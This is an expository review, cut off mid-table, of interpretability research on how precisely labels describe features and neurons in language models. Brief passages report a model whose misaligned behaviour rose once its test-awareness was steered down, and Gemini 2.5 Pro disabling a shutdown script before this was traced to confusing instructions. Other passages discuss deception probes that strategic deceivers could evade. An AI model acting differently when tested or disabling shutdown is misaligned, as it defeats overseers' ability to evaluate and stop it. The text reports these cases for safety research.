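Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group. The top ten had to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the feature's effect had to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests on the output side. These figures depend on the cut-offs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of a single layer. Classifications by Llama 3 70B, made without access to the results, mostly matched theirs.

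In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features had coherent input tokens, but almost none had coherent output tokens. By the last layer this had reversed, and over half of the features had coherent output tokens. So a label based on output tokens would miss what most early features do, and one based on input tokens would miss what most late features do.

To check that these lists reflected real effects, Liu and Deng set one feature at a time to zero on a text where it was active. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the other feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

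A coherent list of tokens can leave a feature's role unclear. The top tokens of one feature in Gemma 2 9B include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". "Trust" is a reasonable label, but it does not show whether the feature matters more in sentences about trusting someone or about doubting them.

Other features have effects that no list of tokens would show. A language model uses attention to move information between tokens, and Liu and Deng found features that change where the next layer's attention goes. Some affect which earlier tokens the model draws on at the current position, while others affect how much later positions draw on the current one. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For the second kind, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

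A label for a feature that directs attention would have to describe how the feature does so. This may not be clear from the texts on which the feature is active or the tokens it promotes. Labels based on effects can therefore be too narrow if they cover only direct changes to the next token.

### When the effect depends on the strength

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this can mislead, because the effect may change at other strengths or when several features change together. They steered a model by adding a multiple c of a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, to its activation vector **h** at every token:

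$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top texts were replies in which the model said it had no personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 replies to each at five strengths. The vector **h** had an average length of about 1,577, so a strength of 1,000 is a large change.

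| Steering strength c | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Weakening the feature made disclaimers rarer, and so did strengthening it. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not have made them rarer. At +500, many replies took on a contemplative voice, and one described the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Contemplative words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. The label "AI self-disclaimer" describes the feature at its usual strength but doesn't predict this change.

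But many of the contemplative replies were repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of the 96 unsteered ones. None of the replies at +500 failed a standard check for loops and very short outputs, so a study relying on that check would have counted them all as fluent.

A clearer example comes from Gemma 2 2B, where steering a similar feature in the negative direction reduced disclaimers from 97% of replies to 61%. Every steered reply also used a collective "we", up from 6% before steering. About 89% of the steered replies passed the stricter check, and their vocabulary was almost as varied as normal.

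The researchers don't estimate how common such switches are. One other Qwen feature's effect increased steadily over most of the range. Another appeared to reverse at high strength, but 89% of its outputs there were word loops or nonsense. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, although many outputs in the relevant range were too repetitive to be informative. The labels also came from the study's own prompts and replies, so top-activating examples from a broader collection might have suggested a better label.

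### Features that stand in for one another

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". At a strength of −500, suppressing any one of them left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three produced text in the form of a recipe, but with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and instructions.

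Suppressing three features disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, so the researchers compared the result with random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. A strict search for the codes found them in 7 of 72 outputs with all three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The researchers then suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen to be active on ordinary tasks, and found the codes in none of 360 outputs. Suppressing these sets often damaged the text too, but in other ways.

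None of the three labels would lead a reader to expect that the features help with tomato soup. The researchers think the model can fill in sensible content as long as some of these features remain. If they are right, removing one feature at a time can make each look less important than it is, because the others compensate. The same problem might explain why swapping single neurons in GPT-2 XL had no visible effect.

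The evidence for this reading is limited. Only seven outputs contained the codes, and four of those were recipes. When the researchers suppressed only the "philosophy of mind" feature, strongly enough to cause a similar distortion, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 outputs. The uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with matched strength reduced the variety of the text about as much as suppressing three. Both did more damage than random directions, so the choice of direction mattered. But most of the difference between one feature and three may have come from the size of the change.

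### A neuron for "John"

A label that describes a neuron's effect on the output can unite inputs that seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron already had a machine-written label, based on when it is active, from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). That label does not mention John, although the labels in this collection were about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures.

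A neuron of this kind adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The same vector can therefore be useful in very different contexts. In this case the activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its vector.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted such vectors with the J-lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into readable concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it averages the effects of small changes in activations over many token positions, and that some positions contribute a lot of noise, so a single reading should be treated with some caution.

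Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things at different times, but the finding suggests that it can respond to a mixture of texts and have a simple effect each time.

Whether such a neuron has a single meaning depends on the criterion. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers have used several, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The same unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible when judged by its inputs, even though it has the same effect on the output in these two cases.

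"Adds *John*" is still an incomplete label. It doesn't specify which facts involve the neuron, and it would apply equally to any other neuron that promotes the same name. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer. A more useful label would describe the contexts in which the neuron promotes "John".

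### Does steering show what a feature normally does?

Critics of steering evidence object that steering can push a model into states that no ordinary text produces. The resulting behaviour may then show more about how the model breaks than about what the feature normally does. Qwen's repetitive replies at +500 are an example.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, collects Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" as each of the model's 442,368 neurons is pushed up and down, one at a time. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the activation vector. Under the strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the same prompt was run in a batch with different prompts. Labeling that neuron "smallpox" would be rash without other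 evidence.

This objection is strongest against labels that depend on strong steering. Several other methods avoid or reduce it. VocabProj and the weight-based account derive their token lists without changing any activations. Liu and Deng's ablations set a feature to zero, which is already its value on most tokens. Interchange interventions take the replacement value from a real input, so the neuron stays within its normal range.

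These methods only partly solve the problem. An interchange intervention combines one neuron's activation for "2000" with the rest of the model's activations for "2023", a combination that real sentences might never produce. Setting a feature to zero while related features remain active can also create an unnatural combination. But these changes are usually much smaller than those in a strong steering experiment, and a label that fails under them is harder to defend.

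Steering can also be informative when researchers control for its side effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that the model's next-token predictions moved by a fixed amount, which made comparisons between features fairer. In the Qwen experiments, the random directions show how much of the damage would occur anyway. The stricter check for repetition separates a new style of answer from broken text.

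Some users need a label to predict how a model behaves when steered. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using both the texts that activate them and the concepts they add to the output, and found that steering a model with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Anyone choosing a neuron for steering needs to know what it does when its activation is raised, even if no ordinary text would activate it that strongly.

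## The view that the right level of detail depends on the purpose

Some researchers conclude that no single level of detail is right for every label, because people use labels for different things. In their view, a label is precise enough when it contains the detail its use needs, and more detail can make it a worse explanation.

Scientists ordinarily choose a level of detail that suits their purpose. An engineer can predict the pressure in a tyre from the amount of air, its temperature and its volume, and a list of every molecule's position would only make the prediction harder. Neural networks are an extreme case, because a complete low-level description already exists. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can account for everything a model does in terms of weights and activations, yet this doesn't help people understand the principles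 behind its behaviour. Any useful explanation has to leave out most of that low-level detail.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept that an explanation can be complete at one level while ignoring details at others. For example, researchers have explained how language models recall facts by describing what large components do, without mentioning individual neurons. But Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers usually choose a level arbitrarily, often because earlier studies used it. If the right level depends on the purpose, researchers need a way to check that a coarse description suits its purpose.

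### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed one standard, proportionality, which says that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. Saying that it was scarlet is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and saying that it was coloured is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored blue.

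The same applies to the acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, in which only the initial D of "Digital" mattered. A label that specified the letter case would be too specific, like "scarlet", and "a word in the name" would be too general, like "coloured".

Which label is proportional depends on the effect being explained. If the model had to give a synonym for "Digital", the word's meaning would matter rather than its first letter. The label "errors in code" may be specific enough to explain why a model predicts an error message, but too general to explain why it predicts a message about division by zero. So we can't judge whether a label is too coarse without specifying what it is supposed to explain.

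### Testing a description of a network that adds

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a formal test. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for setting each one from the others. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The high-level causal model is

$$S = a + b, \qquad O = S + c$$

where O is the output. The researcher then matches S to a part of the network, a set of neurons Π, and supplies a function that translates the activations of Π into a value of S. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always agree. One is to change the network and translate the result into high-level terms. The other is to translate the change first and make it in the high-level model.

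Geiger and colleagues break this simplification into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Interpretability labels use all three. A circuit diagram drops most of the network, a supernode merges features, and the label "plural nouns" merges "cats" and "tables" into one value. Each operation is legitimate as long as the simpler model still predicts the effects of interventions correctly.

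Researchers usually run the test with interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of Π. If the description is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again with the recorded activations in place of the originals. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If H is the high-level model and N is the network, the test for a base input **u** and a source input **v** is

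$$N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(\mathbf{v})}(\mathbf{u}) = H_{S \leftarrow S(\mathbf{v})}(\mathbf{u})$$

The number 12 is informative because, without the swap, the base input gives 6 and the source input gives 15. But one pair of inputs can't confirm the whole description, as the table shows for a second source input, (10, 20, 40).

| What the part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 20, 40) |
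|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 15 |
| b | 9 | 24 |
| c | 9 | 43 |
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 52 |
| b + c | 12 | 61 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 70 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), an output of 12 supports the coarser label "the sum of two of the inputs" but doesn't show which two. Only the other source distinguishes a + b from a + c and b + c. Tests therefore differ in how specific a label they can support, and a researcher who uses only the first pair has no evidence for the more specific label.

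The label "does arithmetic" is compatible with every row of the table because it predicts no particular output, so no swap could show that it is wrong. "The sum of two of the inputs" is also coarse, but an output of 9 would show that it is wrong. In this framework, a coarse label is acceptable if it predicts the result of some intervention, so "does arithmetic" would have to be more specific.

If the part holds a and b separately, swapping all of it still gives 12 and 33, because the output depends only on their sum. The label "holds a + b" is then detailed enough for predicting the output, but not for changing a without changing b.

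*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the model, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match the model's. The procedures (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) always give the same output, so finding out which one a network uses requires examining its intermediate steps.

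Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy. High accuracy supports the description for the inputs tested. The accuracy required again depends on how the description will be used.

### Can researchers match any algorithm to any network?

The test depends on how the researcher translates activations into high-level variables. Suppose a layer stores a, b and c in three separate neurons and has not yet added any of them. A researcher can still describe its contents as a + b, a − b and c. These are 3, −1 and 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3), and 9, −1 and 6 for the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing only the base's a + b value with the source's gives 9, −1 and 3, which translates back to a = 4, b = 5 and c = 3. The later layers add these and produce 12.

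The layer passes the test for a + b, and will pass it for every other pair if the later layers add correctly. But the researcher's translation did the addition. The result shows that a + b is available from the layer, and many readers would take "this layer computes a + b" to mean more than that.

That translation used only addition and subtraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that researchers can match any algorithm to any network if there is no limit on the translation, under fairly mild assumptions. They also trained complex translations for language models with random, untrained weights. These models can't identify the indirect object of a sentence, but the interventions still gave the predicted answer on that task 100% of the time. They concluded that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode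 information.

One reply is to allow only simple translations. Geiger and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, a method that looks for high-level variables in linear subspaces, which are flat regions of the space of activations. A linear translation can perform much less of the task itself, but the a + b example shows that it can still perform part of it. The restriction also assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, so it would rule out a real mechanism that uses a different encoding.

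Another reply is to test the translation on inputs that weren't used to fit it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argued that questions about which computation a system implements are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A translation that has in effect memorised the right answers should fail on new inputs, but one that has learned the task in a general way can still pass.

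Both replies make it possible again for a description to fail, as the test requires. They also mean that a claim such as "this part holds a + b" is incomplete unless it states what kind of translation the researcher allowed. The objection is less serious for a label on a single neuron or SAE feature, because the researcher has fixed the part in advance and can't rearrange the whole layer to suit the label. It is more serious when researchers search for a high-level variable across many neurons, and even more so when several circuits can already account for the same behaviour.

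### Measuring detail in bits

A complex translation is suspicious because it adds to what the explanation has to specify. The description-length approach counts this addition directly, since it measures an explanation by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that someone who understands a set of observations can state them more briefly, as when a formula for a pendulum's motion replaces a long table of positions. They add that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

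Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the idea to whole networks. They divide a network into parts, explain each part in terms people can understand, and split the total description length in two:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = \underbrace{L(\text{explanation})}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})}_{\text{faithfulness}}$$

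The last term is the cost of correcting the explanation until it matches the network, so a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

The "stop" feature shows how these costs trade off. Take the 4,000 texts from the earlier example as the whole collection, and suppose the aim is to specify which 100 of them activate the feature. "The word *stop*" covers 1,000 texts, so a correction has to pick out the right 100. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 texts from 1,000, and specifying one of them takes about 460 bits. The other labels have these costs:

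| Label | Remaining errors | Bits needed to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| "stopping or ceasing" | 3,900 false alarms | about 670 |
| "the word *stop*" | 900 false alarms | about 460 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | None | 0 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 40 missed texts | about 320 |

A few extra words add perhaps a few dozen bits, so here the detail is well worth including. Naming the author of each text would lengthen the label without removing any errors. The best label in this sense is the one where further detail would add more bits than it saves.

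Gauderis and colleagues don't simply minimise the total, however. Because researchers have the complete network, they can measure an explanation's errors directly. So Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the errors and then look for the simplest explanation within it. If f is a part of the network and f* is the version of that part reconstructed from its explanation, they require

$$d(f, f^*) \le \epsilon$$

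for every part, where d measures the difference between the two. The user chooses the tolerance ε and the inputs on which differences count. Someone monitoring a model in normal use might count only ordinary text, while someone planning to edit it would also count what happens under interventions.

This condition rules out labels that are true but uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues cite the label "a mathematical function", which is correct for any part but doesn't help anyone reconstruct it. The label "plural nouns", applied to 101 different features, would pass only if the tolerance were loose enough to ignore the differences between them. The failed attempt to rewrite a layer of Pythia from its labels suggests that ordinary feature labels would fail at any strict tolerance.

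The same reasoning applies to the size of the parts. The paper describes a model that recognises both animals and their colours, with the two mechanisms tangled together. If there were ten animals and ten colours, describing the tangled version could take 100 entries, one for each combination. If researchers can restructure the network into an animal part and a colour part without changing what it does, 20 entries are enough. The division adds a part and some connections, but it makes both labels much simpler. Dividing the colour part again, into one detector for each shade of red, would add parts without simplifying anything unless the task depended on the shade.

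Gauderis and colleagues call this restructuring compressive refinement, and they derive a condition under which a more compact structure guarantees a more concise explanation. They acknowledge that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals and background. Instead of asking people to judge that complexity each time, they use an upper bound calculated from the network's structure. This makes the method easier to automate, but the bound can only be as good a guide to human understanding as its assumptions allow. The user also chooses the tolerance, so the level of detail can vary with the purpose.

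### How two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged progress partly by how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published on 1 December 2025, describes this as a tactical mistake. The team could reduce the reconstruction error, but they didn't know how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let them do.

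Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for those problems. They gave several reasons for the change, including that sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors and that models often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. They described complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and didn't ask others to stop pursuing it.

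Google DeepMind argues that partial understanding can be enough, and its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognised a test.

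The label was useful here, although the 8% figure alone doesn't show that it was accurate. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty in such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the steering.

Anthropic reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning.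 Another reason was that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why a model misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Both statements show experienced teams deciding that useful work doesn't have to wait for a complete description. This is the practical side of the purpose-based view, but neither statement presents a theory of labels. The decisions also reflect urgency, and a team can choose quick results without believing that coarse explanations are better.

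Some researchers dispute the pessimism behind the change. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, detailed descriptions may be much easier to obtain than Google DeepMind assumed, and there would be less reason to settle for coarse ones.

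Others object to judging interpretability by tasks at all. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring researchers to outperform methods that ignore a model's internals favors work that scores well, whether or not it produces any understanding. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and said that their team disagreed about how many. They also pointed out that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

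That reply works only if researchers choose the task before they see the results. Otherwise, they can call almost any label good enough for something.

### Which uses can tolerate a coarse label?

Coarse labels are easiest to defend when researchers are looking for hypotheses. A researcher who searches for features related to deception can then test each one more carefully, so the main harm from a broad label is wasted time. The same applies to reading free-text descriptions of activations for recurring themes. Google DeepMind found SAEs useful for this kind of discovery, such as finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they are looking for, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it instead.

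Naming a behaviour can start an investigation into its cause but can't settle it, so a researcher who stops at the first plausible name risks misunderstanding the behaviour. Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. "Shutdown resistance" describes the behaviour correctly, but could suggest that the model was trying to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. *If We Had a Misalignment Warning Shot* argues more generally that behaviour that looks alarming often has a harmless cause.

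Supporters argue that a monitoring tool only has to raise an alarm at the right times, so a probe for "deception" could be useful even if nobody knew how the model deceives. Critics answer that a coarse probe may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more strategically.

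The experiments in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* support this criticism. The researchers measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Features from a Llama model identified a prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of six cases. A probe like this could be labelled "about to misbehave" while mostly recognising situations where misbehaviour is common.

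One possible remedy is to divide the label into narrower ones. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* replaces "misalignment" with 18 narrower indicators and trains a linear probe for each. This makes an alarm easier to interpret, because a reader can see which kind of thinking set it off. But each probe could still learn to recognise situations instead of the thinking, so each needs its own tests on unfamiliar situations.

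According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a summary of Lindsey's update, Anthropic considers methods that monitor a model's internals too unreliable to be a main defence, but useful for catching problems that other methods miss. A coarse label is easier to accept in this supporting role, because other methods may catch a problem that it misses.

Editing a model usually requires a more detailed label, because researchers have to use it to predict what a change will do. Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall in GPT models. Earlier work had located factual information in the middle layers, which suggested changing those layers to change a fact, but the later research found that knowing a fact's location didn't ensure that an edit there would work. The label "stores facts" may have been accurate, but it left out how the model retrieves and uses a fact. The Sonnet 4.5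 example shows that a coarse label can be enough for a temporary, broad change whose results researchers then measure, but for a permanent edit to one fact, they need a description detailed enough to also predict what will stay the same.

Assurance is the most demanding use, because showing that a model will never deceive its users requires ruling out every mechanism that could produce deception, including those that no label mentions. A coarse label can be right in 99% of cases and still miss the case that matters. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview published in September 2025 that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In another passage, quoted in a Tildes discussion of the interview, he said he did not expect researchers to understand enough of a model's complexities to give robust guarantees.

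Critics of coarse labels can argue that if assurance requires a detailed account of the mechanism, the difficulty of producing one is a reason to work on it, especially as companies give models more authority. Supporters of the pragmatic approach reply that several imperfect checks can reduce risk. That is a reasonable case for using coarse labels alongside other evidence, but not for treating them as a guarantee.

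## Do the standard scores notice a label that is too broad?

Anyone who uses a label needs to know how coarse it is, and their evidence is usually a detection score. This score is much more reliable at detecting labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad, because of the texts researchers use to test the judge.

### Random texts rarely contain the mistake

The "stop" feature from earlier is active only after "don't" or "won't", but suppose a researcher labels it "the word *stop*" and tests the label on 50 activating texts and 50 random ones. This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the judge applies the label perfectly. The judge accepts all 50 activating texts because they all contain "stop". If "stop" appears in one random text per thousand, the chance that any of the 50 random texts contains it is only about 5%, so the judge will usually reject them all. The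 expected score is 99.95%.

Suppose the researcher replaces the random texts with 50 that contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop" or "stop the car". The judge wrongly accepts all of these, so the score falls to 50%, the same as guessing, although the feature and the label are unchanged.

More generally, with a perfect judge, the detection score is ½(r + 1 − q), where r is the label's recall and q is the share of non-activating test texts that fit the label.

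The label's precision in ordinary text also depends on how rare the feature is. If the feature is active in a share π of all texts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

The table applies both formulas to a feature that is active in one text per 10,000 and a label with perfect recall.

| Share of non-activating texts that fit the label | Precision in ordinary text | Detection score with random negatives |
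|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% (such as "the word *stop*") | 9% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 75% |

A label can therefore be wrong about 99% of the texts it covers and still score 99.5%. Narrow labels score much lower. For example, "*stop* after *don't*" scores only 80% because its recall is 60%. Anyone who selects labels by this score will prefer "the word *stop*".

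Fuzzing has a similar weakness when all its test texts activate the feature, as they do in EleutherAI's version. In "please don't stop talking", the label "the word *stop*" picks out the right token, so the test doesn't show that the label is too broad.

Choosing all the test texts at random would create a different problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In a sample with neither, a judge given a label for almost anything rare would get every answer right by predicting that the feature is inactive.

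*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores themselves. Its "extra labels" test starts with a concept that correctly describes a neuron and adds random inputs, which makes the concept too generic. A good score should then fall. In the theoretical version, the broadened concept has perfect recall and 50% precision. A companion test removes correct inputs instead, which makes the concept too narrow. Most of the scores it studied failed at least one of the two tests.

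A balanced test would struggle to detect that the concept is too broad, as the detection formula shows. If the right concept occurs in one text per 10,000, a broadened concept that also matches one wrong text per 10,000 would have half the precision, but its score would be only 0.005 percentage points lower.

### Harder negative examples

The obvious remedy is to use negative texts that resemble the activating ones, as Ma and colleagues did. They also gave labels a structured format with separate components, and used a tree-based method to refine each label over several rounds. Separate components suit a feature that responds to several different things, because a single phrase would have to be broad enough to cover them all. Both changes improved the labels, and testing with similar texts exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

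EleutherAI tried a related test in 2024. For each feature, the researchers found the ten features with the most similar directions and used those features' top-activating examples as negatives. The judge's accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, and it rose again when they used less similar features. But similar features are often active on the same texts, and the researchers did not remove the shared texts. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct answers.

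A label can score low on similar texts and still be useful. "The word *stop*" scores 50% when every negative contains "stop", yet it narrows a search from all text to about one text in a thousand. Random negatives test how well a label separates the feature's texts from ordinary text. To test whether it also excludes texts that resemble those but don't activate the feature, the negatives must be similar. Researchers can estimate a label's precision directly by collecting texts that fit it and counting how many activate the feature, much as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

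In one example from *SAEExplainer*, writing texts to fit a label exposed the mistake. The published label for one feature was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was true of the feature's examples but far too broad.

Random negatives would probably have exposed this label too, because many ordinary texts contain a third-person singular verb. They would be less likely to expose the label "web development instructions" on the feature for the Dart programming language, since few random texts are about web development. So the standard score is least likely to show that a label is too broad when both the feature and its label concern something rare, and large dictionaries contain many such features.

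### Features that are silent on texts like their own examples

Sometimes a label is too broad because the feature doesn't respond consistently to the concept its examples suggest. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and they estimated it without using a label:

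1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature. Ten are top-activating examples, and the other five come from a sample that favours stronger activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

The researchers left labels out of the prompt because they wanted to measure the feature, not the quality of its description. In early trials, adding a machine-written label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general and imprecise.

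If a label accurately describes a feature's examples, texts that fit the label will resemble those examples, so the share that activate the feature, which is the label's precision, will be about the same as the feature's sensitivity. For a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2, even a sensible label would have a precision of only about 20% on such texts. "Sensitivity" usually means recall in statistics, and here it is the feature's recall as a detector of the concept, which is the same as the label's precision as a description of the feature.

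Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the label's score was only 0.24.

People then judged whether the new texts resembled the originals. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. So poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain most of the failures.

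The 6% figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten texts per feature. A feature that activates on 70% of similar texts would activate on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the 23 features that activated on two or fewer. The sample also favours simple features, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when their examples were shortened to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 of the original 10,000 features.

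Low sensitivity doesn't show whether the feature or the label needs fixing. A feature may be active on an arbitrary part of a concept, so no short label will describe it well. Or it may follow a clear rule that its examples don't reveal, like the hypothetical feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". People would rate a new sentence about Tom without "Hello" as similar to the examples, but a better label would predict that the feature is inactive on it.

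The problem may become more common as SAE dictionaries grow, because Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in larger ones. Detection scores, however, tend to improve with dictionary size.

### How much one label's score depends on the test

Even a well-designed score can identify individual bad labels only if repeated tests give similar results. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this on about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels.

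They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

A value near 1 means a feature keeps about the same score when the test changes. A value near 0 means almost all the variation comes from the test. The researchers treated anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Detection (Pythia, Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia, Apertus) |
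|---|---|---|
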